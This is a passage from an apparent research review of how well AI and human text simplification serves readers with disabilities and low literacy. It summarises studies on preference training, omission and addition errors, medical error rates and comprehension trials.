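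The four most consistent readers then compared each model's output before and after preference training, on 50 pairs per model. None of the three models trained on readers' choices did significantly better than its earlier version. Readers chose the new version between 30% and 58% of the time, depending on the reader and the model, and three of the four leaned towards the old versions. Experts clearly preferred the new version of one of the three models trained on experts' choices, and of a second if the team left out one dissenting expert. Models trained on experts' choices predicted readers' choices no better than chance, which suggests that experts' judgments are a poor substitute for readers' own. After training, all six models scored lower on an automatic measure of how close their text was in meaning to the human version.

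This doesn't show that people with intellectual disabilities lack usable preferences. The readers were comparing single sentences without context, many of them about Austrian politics, and sometimes found the two versions equally good. They judged about 60 pairs an hour, while the experts judged 180. Gao and colleagues suggest asking readers to judge one text at a time, which is less work. The more basic problem is that the button records how easy a text seems. A reader who can't see the original can't notice missing content, so even perfectly consistent choices could teach a model to leave things out.

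Mustakova and Sorokin (2026), in *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, also used DPO, but without readers, to simplify texts for foreign learners of Russian at A1 to B1. The model wrote up to seven versions of each text, and an automatic difficulty scorer chose the preferred and rejected versions by how well they matched the target level. This produced up to 102,619 pairs at almost no cost. The best model hit the target level 87% of the time, with A1 the hardest, but that figure comes from the same scorer, whose estimates are off by half a level on average. In a manual check of 60 texts, one annotator found that 75% had grammar at the right level.

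*A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation* (Moreno and Martínez, 2026) instead proposes collecting smaller signals from readers, such as whether they accept a suggested synonym, and calling in an expert when predefined warning signs appear. It draws on an earlier experiment with 25 older adults and 25 people with intellectual disabilities. The older adults rejected every suggested synonym in 16.6% of cases, compared with 7.6% for the people with intellectual disabilities, so a system tuned to one group's answers would suit the other less well.

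### Shortening and explaining

Most of these methods teach a model to shorten text. *Facilitating Cognitive Accessibility with LLMs* gives an Easy Read version of a passage in which Captain Nemo describes his submarine. In the original, the vessel is seventy metres long and eight wide, with two hulls joined by iron bars. In the Easy Read version, it is "huge and solid" and "cigar-shaped". Everything in the Easy Read version comes from the original, so a person or a program can check it by comparing the two.

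Explaining adds something the original lacks. Srikanth and Li (2020), in *Elaborative Simplification*, collected 1,299 such additions from news articles that professional editors had rewritten for children. One article mentions that some mummies still have arteries, and the editor added: "An artery is a tube that moves blood through the body." A dictionary could supply that sentence. The editor then explained that the artery could show whether the person had been healthy, and that explanation depends on the article's topic. Additions that depended heavily on their context were slightly more common than general ones (470 against 406, with 423 in between), so looking up definitions is not enough.

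*Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion* (Wu, Sheffield and colleagues, 2023) treats each explanation added to a simplified text as the answer to a question the reader might ask. About a third of the additions explained what something is. Others gave an example (16%), a consequence (14%), a cause (12%) or a method (8%). The team used one model to predict the question and GPT-3, an early large language model, to answer it. The resulting explanations were much better than those GPT-3 produced without a question.

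Current models can explain what an artery is without help. Deciding whether to explain it is harder, because the system usually doesn't know what the reader already knows. Explaining every sentence might help a child but would exhaust an adult with dementia. Neither study addressed this decision.

Training data and scoring also discourage explanations. Models trained on matched pairs rarely add any, and tend to invent facts when they do. The filter that removed the ice cream pair from the German data would also remove many good explanations, because their content is missing from the hard sentence. Gao and colleagues allowed additions only in clear cases, such as naming Joe Biden where the original mentioned the Democratic candidate in 2020. Google's system penalizes only false and off-topic additions, so a true and relevant explanation should not lower the score, but it raises the score only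 if it makes the text rate as more readable. Easy Read relies on explanations more than other formats do, and checking facts against only the original can't distinguish a helpful explanation from an unsupported addition.

### Generating the pictures

Image models can also draw Easy Read pictures, though ordinary ones tend to add too much detail. In *Steering Generative Models for Accessibility*, Dickenmann, Merzouki and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 17,000 pictograms and icons from three public collections. They also devised an "EasyRead score" from 0 to 1, which is higher for images with few colours, simple outlines, one clear focus, strong contrast, even line thickness and a centred subject. Across 275 images, fine-tuning raised the average score from 0.40 to 0.47. The pictures also matched their descriptions better on a separate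 automatic measure.

Complex scenes remained a problem. Pictures with several people often lost facial features, and a picture of a firefighter on a ladder lost important details. The score measures how simple a picture looks, so a plain black circle would probably score well whatever it was meant to show. Dickenmann and colleagues leave user testing to future work. Their system also starts from a written description of the picture, so a person or another model must first supply one for a sentence such as "You can say no to treatment."

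## What does AI leave out, change or add?

Simplification puts some parts of a text at more risk than others. Conditions, exceptions, hedges, lists and deadlines make official sentences long, so a system that aims for short sentences can get there fastest by cutting them. The following notice is an invented example, but many letters about benefits contain sentences like it:

> Your housing payment will stop on 30 June unless we receive form H2 by 31 May, except that you need not return the form if you receive a State Pension, and if you are in hospital on 31 May we may accept it up to 14 days after you leave.

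The rule and its deadline take up the first 16 words, and the two exceptions take up the other 34. Deleting the exceptions lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade by about 13 through sentence length alone (0.39 × 34). A careful writer can lower it even further, and lose nothing, by splitting the sentence:

> Send us form H2 by 31 May. If we do not get it by then, your housing payment will stop on 30 June. If you get a State Pension, you do not need to send the form. If you are in hospital on 31 May, you can send the form up to 14 days after you leave, but we may refuse it.

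This version has 65 words, 30% more than the original, and the extra length is itself a problem. Schomacker, Gille and colleagues (2023), in *Data and Approaches for German Text simplification*, expect a complete version of a legal text in Leichte Sprache to be longer than the original. They also report that most people with low literacy struggle with anything over half a page of A4, even in Leichte Sprache. A complete version of a two-page letter may therefore be too long for the people who need it, and a version they can finish will leave something out. Schomacker and colleagues propose offering a short summary, a longer version with a glossary and a complete easy version alongside the original, so that readers aren't limited to the summary.

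The table shows one example of each kind of error in a shortened version of the notice.

| Error | Simplified version | What a reader might do |
|---|---|---|
| Content loss | "Send us form H2 by 31 May or your housing payment will stop." | Leave hospital on 3 June, assume it is too late, and never send the form |
| Distortion | "Send us form H2 by 30 June or your housing payment will stop." | Post the form on 20 June, nearly three weeks late |
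| Unsupported addition | "Send us form H2 or phone us by 31 May, or your housing payment will stop." | Phone, and never send the form |

All three readers could lose their housing payment. Google's scoring system gives a missing claim half the weight of a false one, but here the missing exception does as much damage as the wrong date. All three sentences are short, clear and plausible, so nothing in them would make a reader suspect an error. A subtler distortion would be changing "we may accept it" to "we will accept it", which makes a favour that the office can refuse look like a right.

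### AI drafts of policy documents

For *Beyond Readability Metrics*, Kumar, Glazko and colleagues looked for such errors in real documents in August and September 2025. They worked with three US disability advocacy organisations that regularly write plain-language versions of policies, bills and research reports. Five practitioners chose 12 documents that their organisations had already simplified. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, simplify the originals, and the practitioners thought aloud as they read the results.

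The prompt was long and strict. It told the model not to add, infer or summarise anything, not to remove legally important content, and to define any necessary technical term in brackets on first use. The practitioners still found problems in most of the documents:

| Problem | Share of the 12 documents |
|---|---|
| Missing definitions | 92% |
| Accuracy problems | 42% |
| Structural faults | 33% |
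| Erased information | 25% |

The practitioners listed 54 technical terms that needed explaining, and GPT-4o had defined none of them. This may be partly because the prompt asked for definitions but prohibited adding information, and a definition usually adds information.

The most striking accuracy problem was in a simplified murder statute. The original described an unlawful killing by an act "imminently dangerous to another and evincing a depraved mind", but the simplified version said that the law "covers serious crimes like kidnapping, robbery, and more". A reader would not learn that the passage is about killing. US murder laws often mention kidnapping and robbery because a death during one of those crimes can count as murder, so the model may have taken the list from elsewhere in the statute. The words "and more" also hide whatever else the law covers. One of the organisations requires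 its writers to list and define every item.

These percentages count documents with at least one problem, so they don't measure how often GPT-4o makes mistakes, and a long document is more likely to be included than a short one. The sample was also very small, at twelve documents, and the practitioners knew that a machine had written the versions they were judging. Some of the structural faults broke an organisation's own conventions. One organisation, for example, wants flat bullet lists without headings, while the prompt asked for headings. Kumar and colleagues did not apply the same checks to the organisations' own versions, so the study can't show whether the human writers did better. The murder example is wrong by any standard, though, and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network had publicly opposed AI-written plain language that July because of similar errors.

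### The same comment, simplified twice

A model can also simplify the same text differently each time. In *The Accessibility Illusion* (2025), Thakur, who trains academic researchers and editors, describes asking GPT-4 to simplify ten peer-review comments, which experts wrote when assessing finance papers before journal publication. Thakur ran two prompts twice on each comment. One asked for plain language, and the other also mentioned cognitive accessibility.

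In one version, GPT-4 kept the term "sensitivity analysis" without explaining it. In another, it wrote "double-checking your methods". A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation under different assumptions to see whether the result changes, so an author who only looked for mistakes would not have done what the reviewer asked. Many readers would not understand the term in the first version, but they could look it up.

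The AI also simplified other technical terms inaccurately. It changed "endogeneity" to "hidden effects". Endogeneity includes cases where family background influences both education and income, which makes it hard to tell how much education itself matters. A researcher who looked only for hidden effects could miss such cases. The AI also changed "bounded rationality", which means making decisions with limited information and time, to "limited thinking ability". This is wrong and could offend the readers the second prompt was meant to help.

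Thakur chose difficult comments, was the only judge of the results and gives examples instead of counts, so the experiment can't show how common these errors are. One reader of the article objected that losing detail is the whole point of simplifying, and that a long story about a flat phone battery and a missed train can fairly become "I was late to school". This is a good point about stories, but an author needs the details of a reviewer's comment to know what to change, just as readers of the benefits notice need its details to act on it.

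Variation between runs also makes a tool harder to test, because ten good letters do not guarantee that the eleventh will be good, or even that the same letter will come out well if the tool simplifies it again. Some developers make use of this variation. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) describes a system entered in a competition to simplify abstracts from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The system writes five versions of each sentence and picks the one with the highest score. Using Claude Sonnet 4 to write the versions, it came first among the systems that worked sentence by sentence.

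The score depends on how many of the original words are kept (40%), length (25%), shorter words (20%) and typical Cochrane vocabulary (15%). It does not measure factual accuracy. Dropping "not" from a 20-word sentence would lower the score by about 0.02 out of 1, so a version with that error could easily score highest. The prompt also tells the model to delete confidence intervals, as Cochrane's own plain-language writers do, so readers lose one indication of uncertainty.

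### Early tests of meaning

Before large language models became common, researchers mostly judged simplification one sentence at a time. *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (Agrawal and Carpuat, 2023) instead tested whether people could still answer questions about the original after reading a simplified version. For each of 60 passages based on *Guardian* articles, it used three multiple-choice questions to compare the original, a human editor's version and the output of nine systems. The 112 participants were native English speakers who could cope with the originals, so a wrong answer was more likely to come from a fault in the text than from difficulty reading.

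| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% |
| Human simplification | 77.2% |
| Best system (MUSS) | 76.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 74.4% |
| Worst system (Keep It Simple) | 20.5% |

Participants could also answer that the passage did not support the question or any of the options. They chose this answer for at least 14% of questions about each system's texts, and Agrawal and Carpuat conclude that every system makes critical errors. But participants also chose it for 12% to 14% of questions about the original and the human version, so the best system's errors can't explain most of its 14%. The gap between the original and ChatGPT is seven questions out of 180, with one person answering each question, which is too small to rank them with confidence. The worst system clearly failed. It cut the passages to about half their length, and a word-matching analysis also linked deletion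 to unanswerable questions in the other systems.

Three questions can't cover everything in a passage, so a missing exception affects the score only if one of the questions is about it. This limitation of the method matters for official letters.

Earlier work had found factual errors in texts simplified by people as well as by machines. Devaraj and colleagues (2022), whom Agrawal and Carpuat discuss, classified such errors in each sentence by type and severity. Joseph and colleagues (2024) had experts check plain-language summaries of medical evidence and found that automatic measures agreed poorly with the experts' judgments of accuracy.

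### Error rates in medicine

The best figures come from medicine, largely because hospitals want to give patients scan results they can understand. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies from 2022 to 2025, covering 12,922 simplified reports. Thirty-five used OpenAI's GPT models, and about three quarters produced reports in English. The rest covered languages such as German, Turkish, Dutch and Italian.

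Across the 13 studies that could be pooled, 7.2% of simplified reports contained an error, meaning something inaccurate, missing or made up. Only two studies could be pooled for clinically significant errors, which could matter to a patient's care. These errors appeared in 38 of 4,037 reports, or 0.9%. Clinicians rated the reports 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy, but only 3.79 for agreement that a report had no potential for harm.

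These figures are far better than the 42% that Kumar and colleagues found for accuracy, but the two aren't comparable because radiology reports are usually short and follow a pattern, while a bill can run to many pages with exceptions throughout. In the radiology studies, the simplified reports were often longer than the originals because the models added definitions, explanations and analogies. GPT-4o added none of these for any of the 54 terms in the policy documents. Whether a model explains too little or too much seems to depend heavily on the prompt and the type of document.

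### Public administration and other languages

The evidence outside medicine is thinner. The closest evidence on public administration comes from *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), a French project where four language models rewrote citizens' contributions to public consultations as clear statements of opinion. Human annotators then corrected the rewrites. Of the errors they found, 72% were analysis or conclusions that the citizen had not written, even though the prompt forbade additions. Another 12% were misunderstandings or omissions. These are shares of all errors, so we can't tell from them how often the models made mistakes. But an added conclusion is a serious fault in a consultation, because officials may count it as the citizen's own view.

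Dahan, Toledano and colleagues (2026), in *Translate or Simplify First*, also found that additions were the most common error. They tested five ways of prompting a model to both translate and simplify a text, which an immigrant with an official letter might want. They checked 500 English outputs, made from French medical and Wikipedia texts, for errors and found 61. Of these, 41 were unsupported additions, ten were outputs hardly simpler than the original, four were mistakes carried over from one step to the next, and six were changes of meaning, including one that turned pneumonia into a urinary tract infection.

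The model was GPT-3.5, which was already old, and the checkers had no category for missing information, so the total is probably too low. In a separate test, asking for translation and simplification in a single prompt produced the most errors (23 in 100 outputs), while translating first and simplifying in a second prompt produced the fewest (6 in 100). But when French-speaking students rated outputs from the same model for missing information, the single prompt had removed the least, and the separate steps tended to remove more. Choosing a method by counting visible errors could therefore lead a team to the one that leaves out the most.

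Even very short texts can gain new content. In November 2025, Bezobrazova, Sokova and Orăsan (2026), in *Emotion-aware text simplification of user generated content using LLMs*, had GPT-4o simplify 4,947 English social media posts for people with learning disabilities. They told it to keep the emotion and add no facts. "It's how the government treats them" became "The government treats them badly", which turns a neutral remark into an accusation. A sarcastic, angry comment became cheerful praise. A program that labels emotions gave the original and the simplified post the same label in 72.5% of cases. Since the program was only 71% accurate when tested, some of the apparent changes are probably labeling errors.

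### Comparison with human writers

In a keynote at the *1st Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Easy and Plain Language* (2025), Christiane Maaß, director of the Research Centre for Easy Language at the University of Hildesheim, said that AI versions are often easier to read than the originals but fall short of human translators' work, especially in accuracy. Two later medical studies had more mixed results.

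*Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared consent information that doctors wrote for 70 of their patients at a Beijing hospital with versions that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote from the same records in June 2026. Two doctors checked every statement against the records, and a third settled disagreements.

| Texts containing | DeepSeek-V4-pro | Doctors |
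|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content | 27.1% | 0% |
| Inaccuracies | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Omissions | 8.6% | 20.0% |

Only the difference in unsupported content was statistically significant. The model's additions were mostly medically plausible guesses presented as facts about the patient, which makes them hard to notice. The doctors' typical error was leaving out a patient's particular risks. These rates may not apply to simplifying an existing document, because the task was to draft a new text from records and the resulting texts were hard to read.

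Human versions were more complete than AI versions in a study where the task was to shorten a text. *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* compared professional simplifications of older patients' medical reports with versions by Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter Google model. Both expert reviewers judged the human versions more complete, but patient representatives preferred the AI versions on every measure, probably because they were concise and free of jargon. People leave things out too, and the Department of Health's own Easy Read leaflets had many gaps. The different tasks may explain the different results, since DeepSeek-V4-pro had a list of topics to cover, while Gemma 3 had a long report to condense.

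### Which faults have become rarer

Gross failures have declined. Readers in Keep It Simple could answer only one question in five, and the recent studies report nothing similar. Ayesh and colleagues did report wrong-language answers and unchanged copies, but these came from very small models. Accuracy has improved too. In the radiology studies, clinicians rated GPT-4's reports 4.77 out of 5 for accuracy and GPT-3.5's 4.09. Part of this gap may have other causes, since the two models mostly simplified different reports for different judges, but it is large. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which probably make even fewer mistakes.

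Unsupported additions have been the most persistent fault. They were the main error in the French consultations and in Dahan and colleagues' outputs, and they appeared in more than a quarter of the texts by DeepSeek-V4-pro, the newest model in this report with a measured rate. Telling models not to add anything has at best reduced them. A second pass by the model may not catch them either. When Dahan and colleagues split the task into two prompts and gave GPT-4o-mini the source text again in the second, it still repeated all seven mistakes carried over from the first.

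Separate checking programs do better, but they also miss errors. Another task in the 2026 competition that Condrey entered was to find sentences in simplified medical texts that should not be there, such as content with no basis in the source, repetition and leaked instructions. The best team scored 0.82 and Condrey's system 0.81, where 1 means catching every faulty sentence without a false alarm. Condrey also notes that these errors tend to cluster towards the end of a text and to continue once they start, so an editor who checks only the opening paragraphs is likely to miss them.

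## Do readers with disabilities understand AI-simplified text better?

A little evidence suggests that they do, but the older studies tested software that is now outdated. Researchers usually ask experts, students or paid online workers to judge simplified text. Most of these judges could have understood the original, so their opinions are weak evidence of whether someone with an intellectual disability can follow the simplified version. Only a handful of studies have put questions to readers with disabilities.

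### An Austrian test of three versions

*Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough of these tests. Eighteen participants, aged 18 to 32, had intellectual disabilities and came from an educational programme in Austria. Their most common conditions were autism, Down syndrome and developmental delay. The comparison group was 18 people without cognitive impairments, mostly current or former students.

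The participants with intellectual disabilities had all completed compulsory schooling in German and could legally sign their own consent forms. Twelve of them read simplified German at least once a month. Many people who need Easy Read are weaker readers than these participants and have had less practice with the format.

The researchers chose twelve German texts of 100 to 600 words from capito, a company that sells simplification services. Each text had three versions: the original, a simplification by capito's trained writers at CEFR level A2, and one generated by mBART, a multilingual model that Facebook released in 2020 and that the researchers had fine-tuned on other capito documents. Participants read all twelve texts on a tablet over three sessions, each text in only one version. Six people from each group read each version of each text.

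After each text, readers answered four multiple-choice questions with the text still available on the screen. The first question was about the main idea, and the other three were about details. Each question had four options, so random guessing would give a score of about 25%.

Across all the versions, the participants with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly and the comparison group answered 92.8%. Part of this gap may come from the test, since a reader has to keep the question and its options in mind while searching the text. In a memory task, the participants with intellectual disabilities could typically repeat four or five digits in order, and the comparison group could repeat seven.

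The human versions helped both groups most. In the comparison group, the odds of a correct answer were between 1.2 and 5 times as high with the human version as with the original (a 95% interval). The machine versions were no easier for this group than the originals, and were probably slightly harder. Participants with intellectual disabilities did better with the machine versions than with the originals, but the differences among the three versions were smaller and less certain for them. The comparison group's results are also imprecise, because all 18 people answered the same 25 of the 48 questions correctly, so a better text couldn't improve their scores on those questions.

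Capito's writers had produced the human versions, and its staff recruited the participants with intellectual disabilities and ran their sessions. The tablet gave the instructions and recorded the answers, which limits how much the staff could have influenced the results.

Simplification may also help less than its designers expect because it sometimes removes features that weren't causing readers trouble. Säuberli and colleagues describe a study in which Bock and Lange tested 28 people with intellectual disabilities on German sentences and texts. The participants had hardly any trouble with negation and personal pronouns, which many people assume are too hard for such readers.

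### The nine missing answers

The machine versions had a small benefit but kept only part of what the originals said. The researchers wrote the questions without looking at the machine versions, so that the wording would not favour the software. They knew that mBART sometimes deleted information, so they gave each question about a detail the option "Information does not appear in the text". This was the right answer for the machine version in nine of the 36 detail questions, so mBART had lost a quarter of the details they asked about.

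The researchers dropped nine of the 48 questions from the machine versions' results because the model had deleted the answers from the text. Readers could have scored points on these questions by noticing that the answer was missing, so the deletions could have raised the machine versions' scores. Those scores therefore cover 39 questions, while scores for the originals and the human versions cover all 48.

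A reader with only the simplified version loses a deleted fact as completely as a misunderstood one, so there is a good case for counting the nine questions as wrong. The paper gives no separate percentage for each version, but whatever the score on the other 39 questions, counting the nine as wrong would multiply it by 39/48, or about 0.81.

| Score on the 39 surviving questions | Score if the other nine count as wrong |
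|---|---|
| 47.5% | 38.6% |
| 58.5% | 47.5% |
| 92.8% | 75.4% |
| 100% | 81.3% |

If readers with intellectual disabilities scored 47.5% on an original text, they would need 58.5% on the questions still answerable from the machine version to match that score overall. The study found a gain far smaller than 11 points for them, so counting the unanswerable questions would probably turn it into a loss. In the comparison group, even a perfect score on the answerable questions would leave the machine versions well below the group's average.

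The recount is unfair to the software in one respect. The researchers made sure that both the original and capito's human version answered every question, so only the software's versions could lose points for leaving something out. A fair comparison would take its questions from the original alone and score every version on them.

Changed facts raise a similar problem, because the researchers changed the answer key for the machine versions to match what those versions said. If mBART had altered a detail so that a different option became correct, a reader who chose that option would earn a point for learning something false. This scoring makes sense for measuring whether people can follow the sentences, but a patient or tenant needs to know what the original said.

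These results don't show how well current systems perform, because mBART predates ChatGPT and Säuberli and colleagues expected large language models to outperform it. But a system that deletes a lot will score too high on any test that drops the questions readers can no longer answer from its text, however good its sentences are.

### Ratings and reading speed

After reading each text, participants rated it on a five-point scale from very difficult to very easy. Those with intellectual disabilities rated the machine versions slightly easier than the originals, the machine versions' biggest improvement with this group on any measure. But their ratings did not reliably distinguish the originals from the human versions, even though their answers showed that the human versions were the easiest. The comparison group rated the human versions much easier than the originals, and the machine versions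 about the same as the originals.

A developer who relied on the ratings from people with intellectual disabilities would therefore have reported a success that their answers barely support. Säuberli and colleagues suggest two reasons why the ratings were unreliable. Participants differed widely in ability and had little guidance on what each point on the scale meant. Some had also stopped reading, so their ratings may have been partly random.

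Reading speed was even more misleading. The participants with intellectual disabilities averaged 203 words a minute, compared with 168 for the comparison group and 179 for native German speakers on a standard test. Some recorded speeds ran to thousands of words a minute, so people were skimming or skipping the text. They could do this because the text appeared again with the questions. They went through the original texts fastest, presumably because they gave up on them soonest.

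The software may still have encouraged participants with intellectual disabilities to keep reading, since they slowed down about as much for the machine versions as for the human ones. Säuberli and colleagues think the machine versions looked like the simplified texts these readers already knew. The comparison group also read the machine versions more slowly than the other versions, but perhaps because errors made them harder to read.

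How well people read a text aloud can also give a false impression of how well they understand it. In a pilot by Saletta and Winberg, which Säuberli and colleagues also discuss, 20 people with intellectual or developmental disabilities read English texts with simplified words and grammar. The changes significantly affected how many errors they made when reading aloud, but not how many questions they answered correctly.

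### Tests of large language models

Carrer, Säuberli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based Text Simplification for German*, tested GPT-4o and capito.ai, two newer systems that run on large language models. They worked with Easy Language experts, editors who corrected the systems' drafts, and end users, some of whom had cognitive impairments. Users understood GPT-4o's simplifications better, but the study reports no such gain for capito.ai. Both systems did well in the experts' assessments and saved the editors time, making them about 30% more productive than when they simplified a text from scratch.

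This is the best evidence so far that a large language model can help disabled readers understand a text. It also gives another reason not to rely on expert approval instead of testing, because the experts thought well of a system that did not improve comprehension. Perception and understanding differed substantially between groups of participants, so GPT-4o may not have helped all of them equally.

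*Two papers on text simplification accepted at LREC 2026* (2026), a short announcement on a co-author's website, reports that simplification by large language models can improve comprehension, but omits that the study found a gain only with GPT-4o. A customer who relied on the announcement could assume that capito.ai also improves comprehension, which the study did not find.

Weijers, Ooms and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Accessible Information Retrieval for Children With a Mild Intellectual Disability*, studied a different use of GPT-4o. Children with mild intellectual disabilities explored topics of their own choice, using either a chat system based on it or Google search. They understood GPT-4o's language well but had trouble working out what to type. The study compared two ways of finding information, so it can't show whether a simplified text is easier to understand than its original.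 It does show that a chatbot can be hard for these children to use even when they understand its answers, because they have to write the prompts. An existing Easy Read leaflet doesn't require this.

Weijers and colleagues also compared simplifications by GPT-4o with those by Llama 3, an open model from Meta. GPT-4o did better on all five automatic measures, but a language model used as a judge rated Llama 3 slightly better. People preferred GPT-4o for structure, simplicity and trust, and Llama 3 for friendliness and engagement. The ranking therefore depended on the judge, and none of these evaluations measured comprehension.

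Beyond these studies, there is little more than a pilot in which five adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities compared medical reports with versions simplified by a language model. All five preferred the simplified versions and showed better understanding of them. With only five participants, the pilot justifies a proper trial but little more.

This is very little evidence for tools that organisations can already buy. Much more research is aimed at disabled readers but doesn't test what they understand. Gao and colleagues, for example, recorded only which sentence their readers preferred. Bezobrazova and colleagues judged their simplified social media posts with software and their own analysis. Simplification lowered the posts' average Flesch-Kincaid grade from 1.8 to 0.4, but by that measure even the originals would suit a six- or seven-year-old. The researchers warn that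 the formula misses slang, abbreviations and broken grammar, so neither figure shows that the posts are accessible.

### Down syndrome and autism

Saggion and colleagues tested Simplext, their earlier-generation system for simplifying Spanish texts, with people who have Down syndrome. The system relied largely on hand-written rules. Participants read original, human-simplified and machine-simplified texts and answered questions, and the researchers timed their reading. Säuberli and colleagues report no significant differences between the versions, although the participants liked the simplified ones. The human simplifications produced no measurable gain either, so the result is weak evidence about the software. The benefit of simplification may have been small, as in Buell's trial of Easy Read, or the test may have been unable to detect it.

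The largest trial involved autistic readers and had a clearly positive result. *Improving Reading in Adolescents and Adults With High-Functioning Autism* (Cerga-Pashoja, Gaete and colleagues, 2019) tested Open Book, EU-funded software for English, Spanish and Bulgarian that splits long sentences, replaces rare words and idioms, and adds definitions and pictures.

The trial included 153 adults and 90 adolescents. It used a crossover design, so the researchers could compare each person's results on original and simplified texts. Everyone received three texts of each kind, chosen at random, without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read each text and answer multiple-choice questions on it. Adults answered six questions per text, for a maximum of 18 points in each condition, and adolescents answered four, for a maximum of 12.

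| Participants | Original texts | Simplified texts | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 adults in the UK | 12.3 | 13.8 | 18 |
| 54 adults in Spain | 11.5 | 12.4 | 18 |
| 41 adolescents in Spain | 6.5 | 8.1 | 12 |
| 49 adolescents in Bulgaria | 6.8 | 7.4 | 12 |

Adults overall improved from 67% to 74% and adolescents from 55% to 65%. The gain was statistically significant in every group except the Bulgarian adolescents (p = 0.08). This is a useful improvement, and it appeared in at least two languages.

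But participants in the trial read drafts that Open Book had produced and clinical staff had then edited. Cerga-Pashoja and colleagues conclude that autistic people "benefit from automatic text simplification", though their results can't separate the program's contribution from the editors'. The results are evidence for machine drafts with human correction, which is also how a careful organisation would use a language model today.

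The questions may also have favoured the simplified texts. The same clinical teams edited the drafts and wrote the questions, which they aimed especially at passages with difficulties that the simplification was meant to remove. Säuberli's team guarded against this by writing its questions without looking at the machine versions. The study with the clinical teams also reports that 294 people completed the test and that the researchers analysed all their data, but its results cover 243 people, and it does not explain the difference.

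The findings do not extend to autistic people with intellectual disabilities, because the researchers excluded anyone with an IQ below 70 or a documented history of learning disabilities. The adults had an average IQ of 109, and more than 40% had a university degree. Open Book and its editors also targeted idioms and metaphors, which suits readers like these.

Participants also rated the difficulty of each text, and these ratings were again a poor guide to which readers had understood it. On average, people rated the simplified texts easier, in line with their scores. But the Spanish adolescents, who had the largest gain in comprehension, did not rate the simplified texts significantly easier, while the Bulgarian adolescents did, without a significant gain in comprehension. Across individuals, the correlation between ratings and scores was 0.03, practically zero.

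### Dyslexia and deafness

Many dyslexic readers need help only with the words, so software can assist them without rewriting the whole text. In *Simplify or Help?* (2013), Rello and colleagues tested two automatic methods with 96 people, 47 of whom had dyslexia. One method replaced each hard word with a simpler synonym. The other showed synonyms when the reader asked for them, without changing the text. The researchers compared both with the original and with a version simplified by hand.

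The participants with dyslexia rated the texts with synonyms on request as significantly more readable and comprehensible, but their ratings don't prove that they understood more. Unlike the rewriting systems, this method keeps the original text on the page, so no exception or deadline can disappear, and a badly chosen synonym does less harm beside the original word than in place of it.

Alonzo and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion with deaf and hard-of-hearing adults in the United States. Participants read English texts unchanged, with hard words replaced automatically, and with hard words replaced on request. They felt the simpler words helped and preferred to control the replacements themselves. The experiment changed only individual words, so it does not show how deaf readers would cope with text that a model has entirely rewritten.

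A follow-up by Alonzo and colleagues (2021) examined how to measure difficulty for these readers, using texts at several levels of complexity. Among participants with lower literacy, both ratings and comprehension questions in simple language distinguished some of the levels. Among those with higher literacy, only readability ratings did. In the Austrian study, by contrast, people with intellectual disabilities gave answers to comprehension questions that were more informative than their ratings. Ratings may therefore be a reasonable measure for deaf adults who read well but a poor one for people with intellectual disabilities.

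## Does it help non-native speakers and other adults who find texts hard?

The largest trial of AI simplification found a modest gain in understanding, but nearly all of its readers were fluent in English. In 2025 Guidroz and colleagues tested Google's simplifier on 4,563 US adults, using 31 difficult passages on biomedicine, biology, law, finance, literature and technology. They randomly assigned each person to read the originals, the simplified versions, or both. Some groups could look back at the text while answering questions and others could not. Each passage had two five-option questions, so guessing would score 20%. The researchers wrote the questions without seeing the simplified versions, so any fact that the software deleted counted against it, unlike in the Austrian study.

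Among people who could look back at the text while answering, those who read the original got 44.3% of questions right and those who read the simplified version got 48.2%. That gain of 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3) is about one more correct answer in every 26 questions. Scores fell by up to nine points when people couldn't see the text, but the gain stayed at about four points. Simplification helped much more with biomedical passages (14.6 points) than with finance (5.5), aerospace and computing (3.8) or law (3.5).

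The biggest gain, 38 points, was on a question about what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines fibrosis and emphysema. The original passage has phrases like "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma". The simplified version keeps both disease terms but explains emphysema as damage to the air sacs and fibrosis as scarring. It is longer than the original, at 115 words against 90, so the gain probably came from the explanations. It also distorts the original by changing "increasingly recognized" to "becoming more common", since doctors can diagnose a disease more often without more people having it. The question was about the lungs, so this error did not lower anyone's score.

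The trial was open only to people who were native English speakers or used English as their main language. Of the participants, 93% were native speakers, 86% were very or extremely confident in understanding complex written English, and at most 3% had not finished high school. Guidroz and colleagues break the results down by subject matter but not by type of reader, and report nothing about disabled readers.

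In the trial, answers to the hardest questions tended to improve most, but this doesn't show that the weakest readers would benefit most. A definition of "fibrosis" helps a fluent reader who doesn't know the word, but the sentence that defines it is 30 words long, and many people who need Easy Read would lose track of it. The weakest readers in Chinn and Homeyard's review also gained little. The trial is good evidence that explaining technical terms helps fluent adults who are new to a subject, but it provides little evidence about anyone else.

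### Adults with low literacy

Better evidence on weaker readers comes from a consent form that people simplified. Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, tested 192 adults in the US state of Georgia on a form for a colorectal cancer trial. Plain-language editing lowered its Flesch-Kincaid grade from 12.3 to 8.2. Participants judged whether statements about the form were true or false, and scored an average of 9.15 out of 15 with the original and 10.53 with the simplified version. Guessing would score 7.5 on average, so even with the simplified version, readers were only about three points above chance.

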